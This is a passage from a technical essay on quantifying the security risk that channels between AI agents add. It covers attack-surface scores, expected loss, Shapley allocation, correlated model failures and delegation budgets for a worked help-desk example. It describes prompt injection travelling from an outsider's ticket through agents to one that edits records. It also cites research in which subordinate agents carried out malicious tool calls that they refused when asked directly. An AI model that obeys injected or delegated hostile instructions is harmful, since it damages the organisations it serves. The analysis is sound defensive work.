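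There is less evidence that the final scores are right. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, Manadhata, Wing and colleagues searched three public vulnerability databases for both servers and found more reports for Wu-FTPD in each: 1 against 0, 4 against 2, and 7 against 3. This fits the scores for methods, but the counts are small and the databases probably overlap. Manadhata and Wing later found that most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs, including Firefox, lowered the score. They describe their validation studies as exploratory.

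The most persuasive evidence is an anecdote about the Sasser worm, which spread through a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. In Windows Server 2003, Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators as part of a general effort to reduce the attack surface, so Sasser did not affect that version even though it still contained the faulty code. One success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of how often such restrictions work.

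### What the SAP study added

The FTP servers were small C programs. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing applied the method to three versions of a core Java component of NetWeaver, a platform from the business-software company SAP.

All of NetWeaver's code runs with the same privilege, so they had to estimate damage from the source of a method's data instead. The weights came from SAP's analysis of possible attacks: 35 for data that a caller passes in directly, 18 for stored data, and 1 for data from another system. For effort, a public interface counted as 1 and an internal one as 18. A method with two direct inputs and three calls to another system therefore has a damage value of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. Dividing damage by effort gives the method's contribution to the score, which is 73 if the method is public but only about 4 if it is internal.

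The three versions scored 4,649, 4,687 and 5,298. The third version scored highest even though its developers had made one public interface internal in order to reduce risk. That change lowered the score, but new features raised it by more. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that security had simply got worse.

This is why the breakdown is more useful than the total. The researchers built a tool that lists how much each entry and exit point contributes to the score and shows developers how adding or removing a feature would change it. An organisation can ask the same question about adding or removing a channel between agents.

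Some of the details need changing for agents. In Costello's test of Now Assist, both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so a score based on permissions would have rated them the same. As at SAP, the analyst would have to consider something else, such as which tools each agent has. SAP's weights would be a poor model, though, because they give the lowest value to data from another system, and in Costello's test a request from another agent triggered the records agent.

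### What removing code does for security

If a smaller attack surface makes a system safer, then removing unneeded code, known as *debloating*, should help. *Less is more* (Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis, 2019) debloated web applications by removing dead code and code for features that a given group of users does not need. The resulting applications were up to 46 per cent smaller and no longer contained the code behind dozens of known vulnerabilities. *Minimalist* (Jahanshahi, Azad and colleagues) later debloated 12 versions of four web applications, removing 18 per cent of the code on average and 38 per cent of the 45 known vulnerabilities.

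Known vulnerabilities are convenient test cases for debloating, but *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) points out that patching them is usually easier and less risky than removing code. The main benefit of removing code would be protection against flaws that nobody has found yet, which is harder to measure. The case for closing a channel between agents is stronger in this respect, because no patch for prompt injection exists.

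Other researchers cited a falling number of *gadgets* as evidence that debloating improves security, but this measure proved misleading. Gadgets are short sequences of instructions already in a program, which an attacker who cannot insert new code can sometimes chain together. Brown and Pande (2019) argued in *Is Less Really More?* that the number of gadgets hardly matters. An attacker needs only enough gadgets for one attack, so removing hundreds of others may make no difference.

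Removing code can also create new gadgets, because the compiler arranges the remaining instructions differently. When Brown and Pande removed eight lines from one function in a widely used library for transferring data, two gadgets survived, one disappeared and two new ones appeared. They then examined 21 reduced versions of 13 programs. The total number of gadgets fell in every case, but some versions had gained useful gadgets that made them less secure. They therefore proposed measuring what an attacker could do with the remaining gadgets.

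Likewise, the number of channels between agents that an organisation has closed matters less than what an attacker could do with those that remain open.

### Choosing a definition

Writers use "attack surface" to mean different things. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works that use the phrase and found that 71 per cent neither defined it nor cited a definition. They grouped the definitions they found into six themes and advise practitioners to choose one that suits their field. A poster from the same project, by Theisen, Munaiah and Williams, includes "paths through system" among its groups of definitions. This group would suit multi-agent deployments well, since hostile text can pass through several agents before it does any harm. However, Manadhata and Wing's measurement is a list of resources and does not score paths.

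A newer score is easier to calculate but suits agents less well. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari et al., 2025) uses an automatic scanner to find flaws in a program's code. It derives each flaw's damage value from the flaw's possible consequences and severity, and the effort needed to exploit it from public records of similar vulnerabilities. In the paper's example, a flaw that lets an attacker plant a script in a web page has a damage value of 11 × 7 = 77. If exploiting it took an effort of 28, it would contribute 77/28 = 2.75. The score is the sum of these damage-to-effort ratios divided by 300, the ratio for a single worst-case flaw. The score can exceed 1, since two worst-case flaws would give 2, although the paper describes it as lying between 0 and 1.

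This method scores only the flaws that a scanner recognises, which is its main problem when applied to agents. The link between the two Now Assist agents was working as ServiceNow intended, so it would probably have added nothing to the score. Manadhata and Wing's method counts a resource whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it, so it is the better starting point for scoring channels.

### Scoring the help desk

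Scoring the help desk requires a damage value and an effort value for each channel between agents. The damage value represents the channel's *criticality*, or how much harm hostile content would cause by travelling over it. Effort is the reverse of *exposure*, or how easily a given attacker can get hostile content onto the channel. Here the attacker is an outsider who can file a ticket.

The values below are illustrative rather than measured. A channel has a damage value of 4 if it leads to the records agent, which can edit records, and 1 if it leads to the lookup agent, which can only search. The effort is 1 if the outsider's ticket goes straight to the sending agent, and 2 if its text has to get through another agent first.

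| Channel | Damage | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake to records | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Lookup to records | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Intake to lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

Closing the direct channel from the intake agent to the records agent leaves a total score of 3. Any other links in the inventory would need scores too.

Trying other values, as Manadhata's team did with the servers, shows how much the ranking depends on them. The direct channel has the highest score as long as editing records is rated as more damaging than searching documents. Few people would dispute that, so the organisation can be fairly confident that this channel is the most dangerous. Second place is less certain and needs more thought. The lookup agent can find confidential material, so a manager who worries about leaks might give the channel leading to that agent a damage value of 3. That channel would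 then score 3/1 = 3 and overtake the one from lookup to records.

### What the score can and cannot tell an organisation

The score works best for comparing two versions of one deployment, such as the help desk with and without the direct channel. Part of this comparison does not depend on the weights. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) proves that if one version of a system has everything another has and something more, it is open to every potential attack on the smaller version and to additional ones. The proof assumes that everything else stays equal, and it counts any sequence of actions in which data enters or leaves the system as a "potential attack", including ordinary use. Closing a channel therefore reduces the opportunities for attack, but the proof does not show how many of the lost opportunities would have worked.

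A smaller attack surface is not always safer. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which removes a possible target but also the protection it provided. Similarly, an agent that checked every ticket for hostile text would need its own channels, which would raise the help desk's score.

The size of a difference between scores means much less than its direction. Manadhata and Wing intend their numbers to work like lengths or weights, so that 4 is twice as much as 2. But they derive the numbers by ranking the levels and then judging how far apart they are, and they call the exact choice of values subjective. Unless an organisation has evidence for the gaps between levels, it should treat the scale as ordinal, giving only an order. A fall from 7 to 3 then does not mean that the danger has fallen by 57 per cent. If editing records had a damage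 value of 10 instead of 4, the same change would take the total from 16 to 6, a fall of more than 62 per cent.

More elaborate scoring systems still require judgement. OWASP's Risk Rating, for example, averages many factors to get a likelihood and an impact, then multiplies the two. According to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which applies such systems to attacks on language models, the many factors make the rating more dependent on expert knowledge.

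There is also no agreed way to combine scores, as the website Delegation Risk Framework notes in *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*. Each of the simple methods has problems:

- A sum can make many small dangers look worse than one large one. Manadhata and colleagues give the example of a system with 1,000 entry points that score 1 each, which gets a higher total than a system with a single entry point that scores 999, although the first is intuitively safer. They expect such extremes to be rare among similar systems. Among agents they may not be, since one agent may only search while another can make payments.
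- An average can rise when a channel closes. The help desk's average is 7/3, or about 2.3. Closing the least dangerous channel, from intake to lookup, would raise it to 3.
- The maximum ignores everything except the worst channel. It would not change if the organisation closed both of the others.

In risk analysis, the risk from a set of events is each event's probability multiplied by its consequences, summed over all the events. Manadhata and colleagues use this formula to score the attack surface but set every probability to 1, as if every method had a flaw that an attacker could exploit, because nobody can reliably predict where undiscovered flaws are. This assumption is cautious and reasonable for comparing programs. But the resulting score doesn't measure how often an attack will succeed or how much damage it will do, so a manager cannot weigh it against the hours of staff time that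 a channel saves.

For agents, the effort value is probably the weakest part of the method. In ordinary software, effort depends on access rights, which an analyst can read from the code or the settings. The attacker in Costello's test needed only the right to file a ticket. The rest of the work was writing text that the model would follow, and a list of permissions doesn't show how hard that is. That difficulty may also change when a vendor updates the model, even if every channel and permission stays the same.

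*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of a system for running AI agents, tries to fill this gap by measuring the probability that an attack succeeds instead of assuming it. The researchers attack each exposed part repeatedly and record how often they succeed. They multiply this rate by the share of the system that the attacker could reach and by other factors, including how much privilege the attacker gains. Adding up the results for all parts gives the attack surface. This bases the effort value on evidence, but an organisation has to run the attacks, and the results apply only to the kind of attacker it tested.

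Measuring each part more accurately would still not account for routes. Suppose the help desk has closed its direct channel and has a score of 3. Closing the channel from intake to lookup would lower the score to 2, and closing the one from lookup to records would lower it to 1. The second option scores better, but either one cuts the only remaining route from a ticket to the records agent.

The scores also depend on each other. The channel from lookup to records has an effort value of 2 because an outsider's text can reach the lookup agent through the intake agent. If the channel from intake to lookup closes, the outsider has to get hostile text into an internal document, which is presumably much harder. The effort value for the channel from lookup to records should then rise and its score should fall, even though the channel itself hasn't changed. Adding up separate scores doesn't account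 for this, so the analyst has to follow the text along each route and estimate the expected loss.

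## Calculating the risk that one more delegation pathway adds

The attack surface score sets every probability to 1. Replacing these with estimates gives the *expected loss*, the sum of each harm's probability times its damage. If the probabilities are per year and the damage is in dollars, the expected loss is in dollars per year, and a manager can compare it with the cost of the staff time that a channel saves. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute calls this sum *delegation risk* on its Delegation Risk Framework website. The framework's *Core Concepts* gives the example of an employee who can write cheques. A clerical error has a probability of 0.01 and costs $1,000, an unauthorised payment has a probability of 0.001 and costs $50,000, and fraud has a probability of 0.0001 and costs $500,000. The expected losses are $10, $50 and $50, so the delegation risk is $110.

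The overview page of the Delegation Risk Framework applies the same sum to a research assistant made of three agents. The agent that deploys code has an expected loss of $1,100, of which $1,000 comes from buggy code and $100 from malicious code. A coordinator adds $520 and a summariser $150, for a total of $1,770. The website then adds a program that catches 99 per cent of malicious deployments and gives the new total as $671. By its own figures the total should be $1,671, because the program cuts the $100 to $1 but does nothing about ordinary bugs. Since those bugs cause most of the risk, the program reduces the total only slightly.

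The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Introduction* says that the result is "only as good as your estimates" and that the approach has had little testing on AI systems at scale. Even rough estimates are still useful, because colleagues can debate a stated probability of 0.2 in a way they cannot debate "high risk".

### The help desk in dollars

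*Marginal risk* is the expected loss with a channel open minus the expected loss with it closed, everything else unchanged. Writing *L*(*S*) for the expected loss when the set *S* of channels is open, the marginal risk of a channel *c* is:

*L*(*S* with *c*) − *L*(*S* without *c*)

The help desk from the earlier sections is small enough to calculate the added risk by hand. All the inputs below are invented to show the method.

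| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Probability that an attacker hijacks the intake agent in a given year | 0.10 |
| Probability that hostile instructions then pass from intake to lookup | 0.3 |
| Probability that they pass from lookup to records | 0.2 |
| Probability that they pass from intake to records | 0.2 |
| Cost of a hijacked records agent | $500,000 |

If the channels succeed or fail independently, the analyst can combine these numbers with two rules. Along one route, every step has to succeed, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities. With several routes, the attacker needs only one, so the analyst calculates the probability that all of them fail and subtracts it from 1. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) uses the same rules for computer networks in water treatment plants.

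1. With only the relay route open (intake to lookup to records), instructions get through with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.06 × $500,000 = $3,000 a year.
2. With only the direct channel open, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.2 × $500,000 = $10,000.
3. With both open, both fail with probability 0.94 × 0.8 = 0.752, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.248. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.248 × $500,000 = $12,400.

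The marginal risk of the direct channel is therefore $9,400 if the relay route is already open and $10,000 if it is not.

Adding the two routes' separate losses would give $13,000, which counts $600 twice, since an attacker who succeeds by both routes still hijacks only one records agent. When the probabilities are small, the sum is close enough, and it overstates the loss rather than understating it. Another easy mistake is to include the 0.10 in each route's probability before combining them, which gives $12,940. This treats the routes as if each began with a separate hijacking of the intake agent.

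### What the probabilities have to mean

The value of 0.2 for the direct channel covers everything an attacker might try after hijacking the intake agent. A test usually measures the probability that a single attempt succeeds, which can be much lower. Suppose 0.2 and 0.06 were the single-attempt probabilities for the direct channel and the relay, and the attacker could make ten independent attempts on each before anyone noticed. The expected loss would then be about $44,600 with the direct channel alone, $23,100 with the relay alone and $47,100 with both.

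Closing the direct channel removes three quarters of the loss if the attacker has one attempt, but only about half if the attacker has ten, because repeated attempts have a good chance of eventually getting through the relay. An organisation that cannot limit the number of attempts therefore has to worry more about routes where each attempt is less likely to succeed.

The probabilities also depend on the state of the sending agent. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, account for this in ordinary errors. They estimate how each message affects the receiver's risk of error if the sender was right and if it was wrong, weight the two estimates by the sender's own estimated risk, and carry the result forward to the next agent. Following risk over several steps improved their predictions in sequential systems by 0.03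 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The gain is modest, but separating the two cases is also useful for analysing attacks. If the records agent makes a damaging edit after 20 per cent of hostile messages, and would have made one 5 per cent of the time anyway, the hostile messages account for only 15 percentage points. The help desk example sets this baseline to zero by assuming that the records agent does no damage unless someone hijacks it.

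Testing the records agent alone would probably give too low a figure. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) compared six leading models working singly and in pairs where one delegated to the other. Under delegation, the rate of malicious tool calls reached 65 per cent on tasks that the same model mostly refused when a user asked directly. One reason was that subordinate agents tended to comply with instructions from the agent above them. The probability is therefore specific to each channel's sender and receiver.

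### A channel's risk depends on which others are open

Opening the channel from intake to lookup adds nothing to the risk of a hijacked records agent if the lookup agent cannot reach the records agent. If it can, the channel adds $3,000 to that risk, or $2,400 if the direct channel is also open.

| Channel to be opened | No others open | One other open | Both others open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake to lookup | $0 | $3,000 if it is lookup to records, otherwise $0 | $2,400 |
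| Lookup to records | $0 | $3,000 if it is intake to lookup, otherwise $0 | $2,400 |
| Intake to records | $10,000 | $10,000 | $9,400 |

Two channels on the same route each increase the risk the other adds, because an attacker needs both. If they are on alternative routes, the attacker needs only one, so each slightly reduces the risk the other adds.

An organisation that approves channels one at a time can miss the risk they create together. Suppose one team opens a channel from intake to lookup in March, and a reviewer correctly estimates that it adds no risk to the records. In June another team asks for a channel from lookup to records. Neither of those agents reads outsiders' tickets, so a reviewer who considers only those two may approve it too. Each approval seems reasonable, but together they give the public a second route to the company's records. A reviewer should recalculate the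 expected loss for the whole system each time and record which other channels were open, because the March estimate stopped being valid when the June channel opened.

The relay route is realistic. In CFH-Hard, one of the cases Yang and colleagues analysed, outside content enters the system, passes through agents that the others trust, and reaches an agent that can write code or send email.

Some harms depend on a combination of abilities, which is harder to see on a map of routes. Leaking a confidential document into an outsider's ticket, for example, takes both the lookup agent and the records agent. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden outcome separately may be able to reach it together. The proof needs only two abilities that jointly enable a third, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations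 for decades. The more informative result is that 42.6 per cent of a sample of 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks contained at least one step that needed several abilities at once. Spera did not measure how many of those combinations were dangerous. But an analyst who lists harms one agent at a time will miss those that require several agents, and so leave them out of the expected loss.

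### Dividing the total among the channels

A manager may want to divide the $12,400 among the channels, for example to give each team a share of a risk budget. The channels' marginal risks do not add up to that total. Starting from the full system, closing the direct channel alone saves $9,400 and closing either of the other two alone saves $2,400, so the three savings sum to $14,200.

*Shapley values*, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint gain among players, solve this problem. The analyst considers every possible order of opening the channels one at a time, calculates how much risk each channel adds when it opens, and averages the results for each channel.

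| Order of opening | Intake to records | Intake to lookup | Lookup to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct channel, intake to lookup, lookup to records | $10,000 | $0 | $2,400 |
| Direct channel, lookup to records, intake to lookup | $10,000 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Intake to lookup, direct channel, lookup to records | $10,000 | $0 | $2,400 |
| Lookup to records, direct channel, intake to lookup | $10,000 | $2,400 | $0 |
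| Intake to lookup, lookup to records, direct channel | $9,400 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Lookup to records, intake to lookup, direct channel | $9,400 | $3,000 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$9,800** | **$1,300** | **$1,300** |

The averages add up to $12,400. The two relay channels get equal shares because neither does any harm without the other, even though hostile text passes through one more easily.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the risk of an extreme event among agents' individual actions, and describes the properties that make them suitable. The shares sum to the total risk, anything that never affects the risk gets zero, and any two things with the same effect get equal shares. Shares can also be calculated separately for each harm and then added. Suppose a hijacked lookup agent might leak a document, at an invented cost of $20,000.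 The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.3 × $20,000 = $600, and all of it goes to the channel from intake to lookup, whose share rises to $1,900.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* recommends applying Euler allocation, another method from finance, to AI. It measures how the total risk changes when each holding grows slightly. A channel is usually either open or closed, so Shapley values fit better.

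A Shapley value is an average over situations that mostly do not exist, so it is the wrong number for deciding which channel to close. Closing the channel from intake to lookup would save $2,400 in the full system, not the $1,300 given by its Shapley value. Shapley values also become hard to calculate exactly as channels are added. With 20 channels there are more than a million combinations of open and closed, so an analyst would have to randomly sample the orders in which channels could be added.

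The additive score of 7 from the previous section also ranks the direct channel first, but understates its importance. The direct channel contributes 4 of the 7 points, or 57 per cent, compared with 79 per cent of the expected loss by Shapley value. The difference is bigger after the direct channel is closed, because the score still ranks one of the two relay channels above the other, even though closing either one removes the remaining $3,000 of expected loss.

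### When the agents share a model

Everything so far assumes that the channels succeed or fail independently. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025), which calculates how an attack spreads through a company's computers, makes the same assumption and describes it as standard because it keeps the problem manageable. The assumption fits agents poorly because many deployments run all their agents on one language model, and text that compromises the model in one role may also compromise it in another.

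If hostile text passes each of two steps with probability 0.2, and the steps are independent, it passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If whatever passes the first step always passes the second, the probability is 0.2, and the second step adds no protection.

The table below shows the effect on the help desk. In the last row, any text that passes one of the two channels rated 0.2 also passes the other, as well as the easier channel from intake to lookup. In the middle row, half of attacks behave this way, and the other half pass or fail at each channel independently.

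| How the channels fail | Relay route alone | Direct channel alone | Both open | Saved by closing the direct channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $3,000 | $10,000 | $12,400 | $9,400 |
| Half and half | $6,500 | $10,000 | $11,200 | $4,700 |
| Together | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

The total expected loss falls a little, because two routes that fail together give the attacker effectively one chance. But the relay becomes as dangerous as the direct channel, so closing only the direct channel is wasted effort. An organisation that assumed the routes fail independently would expect to save $9,400 a year and might save nothing.

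The standard rules for combining trust can mislead when applied to the probability that an attack gets through. The Delegation Risk Framework allows either multiplying the trust levels along a chain or taking the lowest one. For levels of 0.8 and 0.7, these rules give 0.56 and 0.7. It recommends starting with multiplication, partly because it is conservative. Multiplication gives the lower number, which is cautious for trust but optimistic for the probability of a successful attack, so taking the minimum is the more cautious choice for attacks. For the help desk's relay, the two rules give 0.06 and 0.2, which are best read as a range.

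How close real systems are to either end is uncertain. There is good evidence that different models make the same mistakes, which suggests that buying models from several suppliers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed, so the problem may grow as models improve.

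Other tasks show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, although some of the questions may have leaked into the training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a programming study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Much earlier, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by human programmers also tended to fail on the same inputs.

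Choosing models that differ from one another seems to reduce errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models compose text by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of equally capable models. Tieman and Markou left systems of agents for later work.

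None of these experiments measured whether two agents obey the same hostile instruction, which is what the help desk needs to know. Relaying might reduce the overlap, since each agent rewords the message and the next one has a different job. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Modeling Approaches* describes a direct way to find out. The tester collects the attacks that got past the first agent, runs them against the second, and compares the result with the second agent's usual rate. If the second agent falls for 20 per cent of attacks in general but 70 per cent of those that beat the first, the probability for the two steps is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, not 0.04. The same page advises distrusting such measurements when they rest on fewer than 1,000 test attacks. (Its formula for the number of protective layers a system needs is best avoided, because it gives 12 for an example where the website prints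 7.)

Correlation also weakens checks that an organisation adds to a channel. In an example from the Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglements*, three filters that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would together stop 99.9 per cent if they were independent. With shared blind spots, they might stop only 95 per cent (an illustrative figure), letting through 50 times as many attacks. The framework's *Formal Definitions* notes that cutting communication between agents does not remove this kind of correlation, because similarly trained agents can make the same mistake without exchanging a message. An outsider who can write to two similar agents separately can still fool both with the same text, even if the channel between them is closed.

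### Rare and large losses

Under these assumptions, a help desk loses $500,000 about once in 40 years and nothing in the other years, which averages $12,400 a year. A large company might be content with that average, but a $500,000 loss might bankrupt a small one. Two measures from finance describe the bad years better. *Value-at-risk* at 5 per cent is the loss that the company will not exceed in 95 per cent of years. *Conditional value-at-risk* at 5 per cent is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of years.

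| Measure | Both routes open | Direct channel closed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $12,400 | $3,000 |
| Value-at-risk at 5 per cent | $0 | $0 |
| Value-at-risk at 1 per cent | $500,000 | $0 |
| Conditional value-at-risk at 5 per cent | $248,000 | $60,000 |

Value-at-risk can be misleading for a single rare disaster. At the 5 per cent level, the direct channel appears to add no risk, because the disaster has a probability of only 2.48 per cent. At the 1 per cent level, the same channel accounts for the entire half million. Conditional value-at-risk does not jump this way, so it is the better measure for channels.

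Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, calculate both measures for chains of agents. They search a known graph of possible chains for the one with the smallest tail loss, where a chain's loss is the largest loss of any agent in it. Checking every chain in a large graph would take too long, so their algorithm divides a risk budget among the agents. If the company accepts a 10 per cent chance that some agent exceeds a loss limit, it might allow 6 per cent for one agent and 4 per cent for another. The chance that at least one of them exceeds the limit cannot be greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the chain stays within 10 per cent. The algorithm works through the graph from start to finish and tries different ways of dividing the budget at each step. In a simulated maze with eight agents in each chain, it gave one agent 2.3 of the 10 percentage points and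 another none.

The limit holds whether or not the agents fail independently. Independence affects only how close the estimate is to the true figure. With independent losses, enough samples and a 10 per cent budget, the estimate is too cautious by at most half a percentage point. In an artificial test, the estimates stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but failed when the correlation was complete.

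This work is useful for choosing which agents should do a job, but it fits attacks less well. Shabadi and Alur assume that the company picks one chain and runs it, whereas an attacker can use any open chain, including those the company never uses. They tested the algorithm on simulated navigation, object handling and box carrying, using agents that were trained by trial and error and did not include language models. They note that before the algorithm could be used with language models, someone would have to define the loss, perhaps with another model as a judge, which may be expensive and unreliable.

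### Agents that create further agents

Shabadi and Alur's method needs the whole graph in advance, but some agents create others as they work, so the whole graph does not exist until the job is finished. A coding agent might start several helpers to diagnose a fault, and each of these might start more. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Molly Wang, September 2026) proposes *Progressive Risk Vesting*, a way to limit the total risk in such cases.

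The idea is to separate handing over work from handing over the right to act. New agents start in a sandbox, where external controls prevent them from causing the harm that the organisation wants to avoid. Creating them uses computing time but none of the risk budget. The budget pays only when an agent receives authority for an action that nobody can undo, such as deploying code or making a payment. A program outside the agents, which Wang calls the governor, decides on each request:

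1. It fixes the details of the request, including which agent made it and which agents that one descends from, so that nobody can alter them later.
2. It applies ordinary rules about permissions and destinations, and refuses anything that breaks them.
3. It sets a limit on the probability that the action causes a catastrophe, given everything known at that moment. This limit is the charge.
4. It refuses the request if the charge is more than what remains in the budget.
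5. Otherwise it deducts the charge and allows the action once. There is no refund afterwards, and a second attempt needs a new charge.

At the help desk, the agents could draft any number of corrections, and the governor would deduct from the budget only when the records agent applied one. This works only if drafting in the sandbox can't affect anything outside it. If reading a confidential document is itself a serious harm, the governor must deduct for that too.

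To prove that the budget holds, let *δ* be the budget, *H*ᵢ the event that the *i*-th authorised action causes a catastrophe, and *a*ᵢ that action's charge.

- The probability of at least one catastrophe is no more than the sum of the probabilities of each *H*ᵢ. This is the same rule that Shabadi and Alur use, and it holds however the events depend on each other.
- The probability of each *H*ᵢ is the average, over all the histories that could have come before it, of its probability given that history. The governor has made sure that this is never more than *a*ᵢ.
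- The sum is therefore no more than the average total of the charges, and the governor never lets that total exceed *δ*.

With a budget of 0.05 and a charge of 0.01 for each action, the governor can allow five actions, and the probability of any catastrophe is at most 5 per cent. The result holds for any number of agents and any pattern of delegation, even if all the agents share a model, but it depends on the charges being right.

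A risk estimate that is right on average can still be too low for the actions an agent delegates. Wang gives an example in which half of the candidate actions are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2*r*. A monitor that reports a risk of *r* for all of them is correct on average. But if the parent agent passes only the difficult cases upwards, and those are the risky ones, every action that reaches the governor has a risk of 2*r*. With *r* = 0.01, five charges of 0.01 use up the budget of 0.05 while the actions carry a combined risk of nearly 0.10. Delegation often selects cases in this way, since an agent handles the routine work itself and asks for help with the rest, so the charge has to account for how the request came to be made.

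A parent agent can divide its budget among its descendants but must not copy it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to spend 100 units that produces two successors. If each inherits the same permission, together they can spend 200 without either exceeding its own limit. Also, if one successor keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to send data outside, together they could leak data that neither could leak alone.

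Wang also considers what happens without a budget, when each agent with authority can give authority to others. This depends on the *authority reproduction number*, the average number of further agents to which each agent with authority gives it. It equals the number of helpers each agent creates multiplied by the share of them that receive authority. An agent that creates three helpers and gives authority to 30 per cent of them has a number of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. With ten helpers and a share of 5 per cent, the number is 0.5, so a wide search can involve less risk than a narrow one.

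Wang calculates the total risk when each agent with authority has a small probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and passes authority to an average of *R* new agents. The total risk is about *p*/(1 − *R*) when *R* is below 1. When *R* is exactly 1 and the number of new agents follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts, the total risk is about √(2*p*). These formulas give the following values for *p* = 0.001.

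| Authority reproduction number | Average number of agents that ever hold authority | Approximate risk of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | No finite average | 0.045 |

The risk that extra delegation adds therefore depends heavily on how much delegation there already is. Raising the number from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total risk from 0.002 to 0.0025, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 increases the risk more than fourfold. If each agent creates three helpers, the increase from 0.9 to 1 means promoting a third of them instead of 30 per cent, a change that is easy to miss in a settings file.

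If each agent delegates to more than one other agent on average, the chain of authority may never end, and making each agent safer by reducing *p* eventually stops helping. At an average of 1.4, Wang calculates a total risk of 51.86 per cent when *p* is 0.005. Reducing *p* to 0.00001 lowers the total only to 51.10 per cent, because that is the probability that the chain goes on forever, in which case something eventually goes wrong. Real chains do end, and limiting their depth removes this minimum, but it does not guarantee that the remaining risk is acceptable.

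A shared model sets another kind of minimum on the total risk. If all the agents have a common defect with probability 0.01, and it always leads to a catastrophe, the total risk cannot fall below 0.01. At a reproduction number of 0.5, the defect would raise the total risk from 0.002 to about 0.012. The formulas for the reproduction number leave out this risk because they assume independence. The budget accounts for it if the charges include the chance of a defect.

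Wang's numerical studies are synthetic and do not measure the safety of any deployed system. In one, Wang simulated 200,000 jobs to compare deducting from a budget for every helper created with deducting only for the helper that acts. With a budget of 0.05 and a deduction of 0.01 per helper, the first rule allows at most five helpers. The second allowed the parent to choose the best of 14, which improved the average result by 5.75 per cent after computing costs. The gain has a sound basis, because a helper that never acts should not use up the budget, but its size depends on the simulated quality scores and costs.

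The paper does not explain how to obtain valid charges, and Wang warns that a change in the incoming work or a deliberate attack could make them wrong. This gap is serious for channels that carry outsiders' text, because an attacker will look for requests whose risk the governor underestimates. The charges need evidence from attacks on the system as deployed, including its own method of choosing which requests to pass on.

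## Testing the channels by attacking them

An organisation can replace guessed probabilities with measured ones by attacking a test copy of its own system. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) outlines a basic method in which testers insert a hostile message at a chosen point, observe the effects further along, and average the results over repeated runs because agents' behaviour varies between runs.

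In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) applied this method to individual channels. They mainly measured criticality rather than exposure. Their attack success rate for a channel covers everything that happens downstream, including every route the content can take and any tendency of agents that share a model to make the same mistake, which an analyst would otherwise have to estimate separately.

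### Corrupting one channel at a time

The test has four steps, which the researchers repeated for each channel and each task:

1. Run the system with no attack, and keep only the tasks it gets right.
2. Run it again, intercept the messages on one channel, and have a language model rewrite them so that they are relevant but wrong.
3. Leave everything else alone. The receiving agent may ignore the false message, repeat it or build on it.
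4. Count the attack as a success if the final outcome is now wrong.

In one example, a customer-service system should refuse a request. Rewriting what the database agent reports makes the system approve it.

Li and colleagues used three kinds of task. The customer-service task had 20 invented cases about refunds, exchanges and warranties. Each of its five roles was given only part of the information, so one agent had the customer's records and another had the policy. The software task used 50 short programming problems, and every agent was given the full specification. In the third task, identical agents debated 75 questions in mathematics and common sense.

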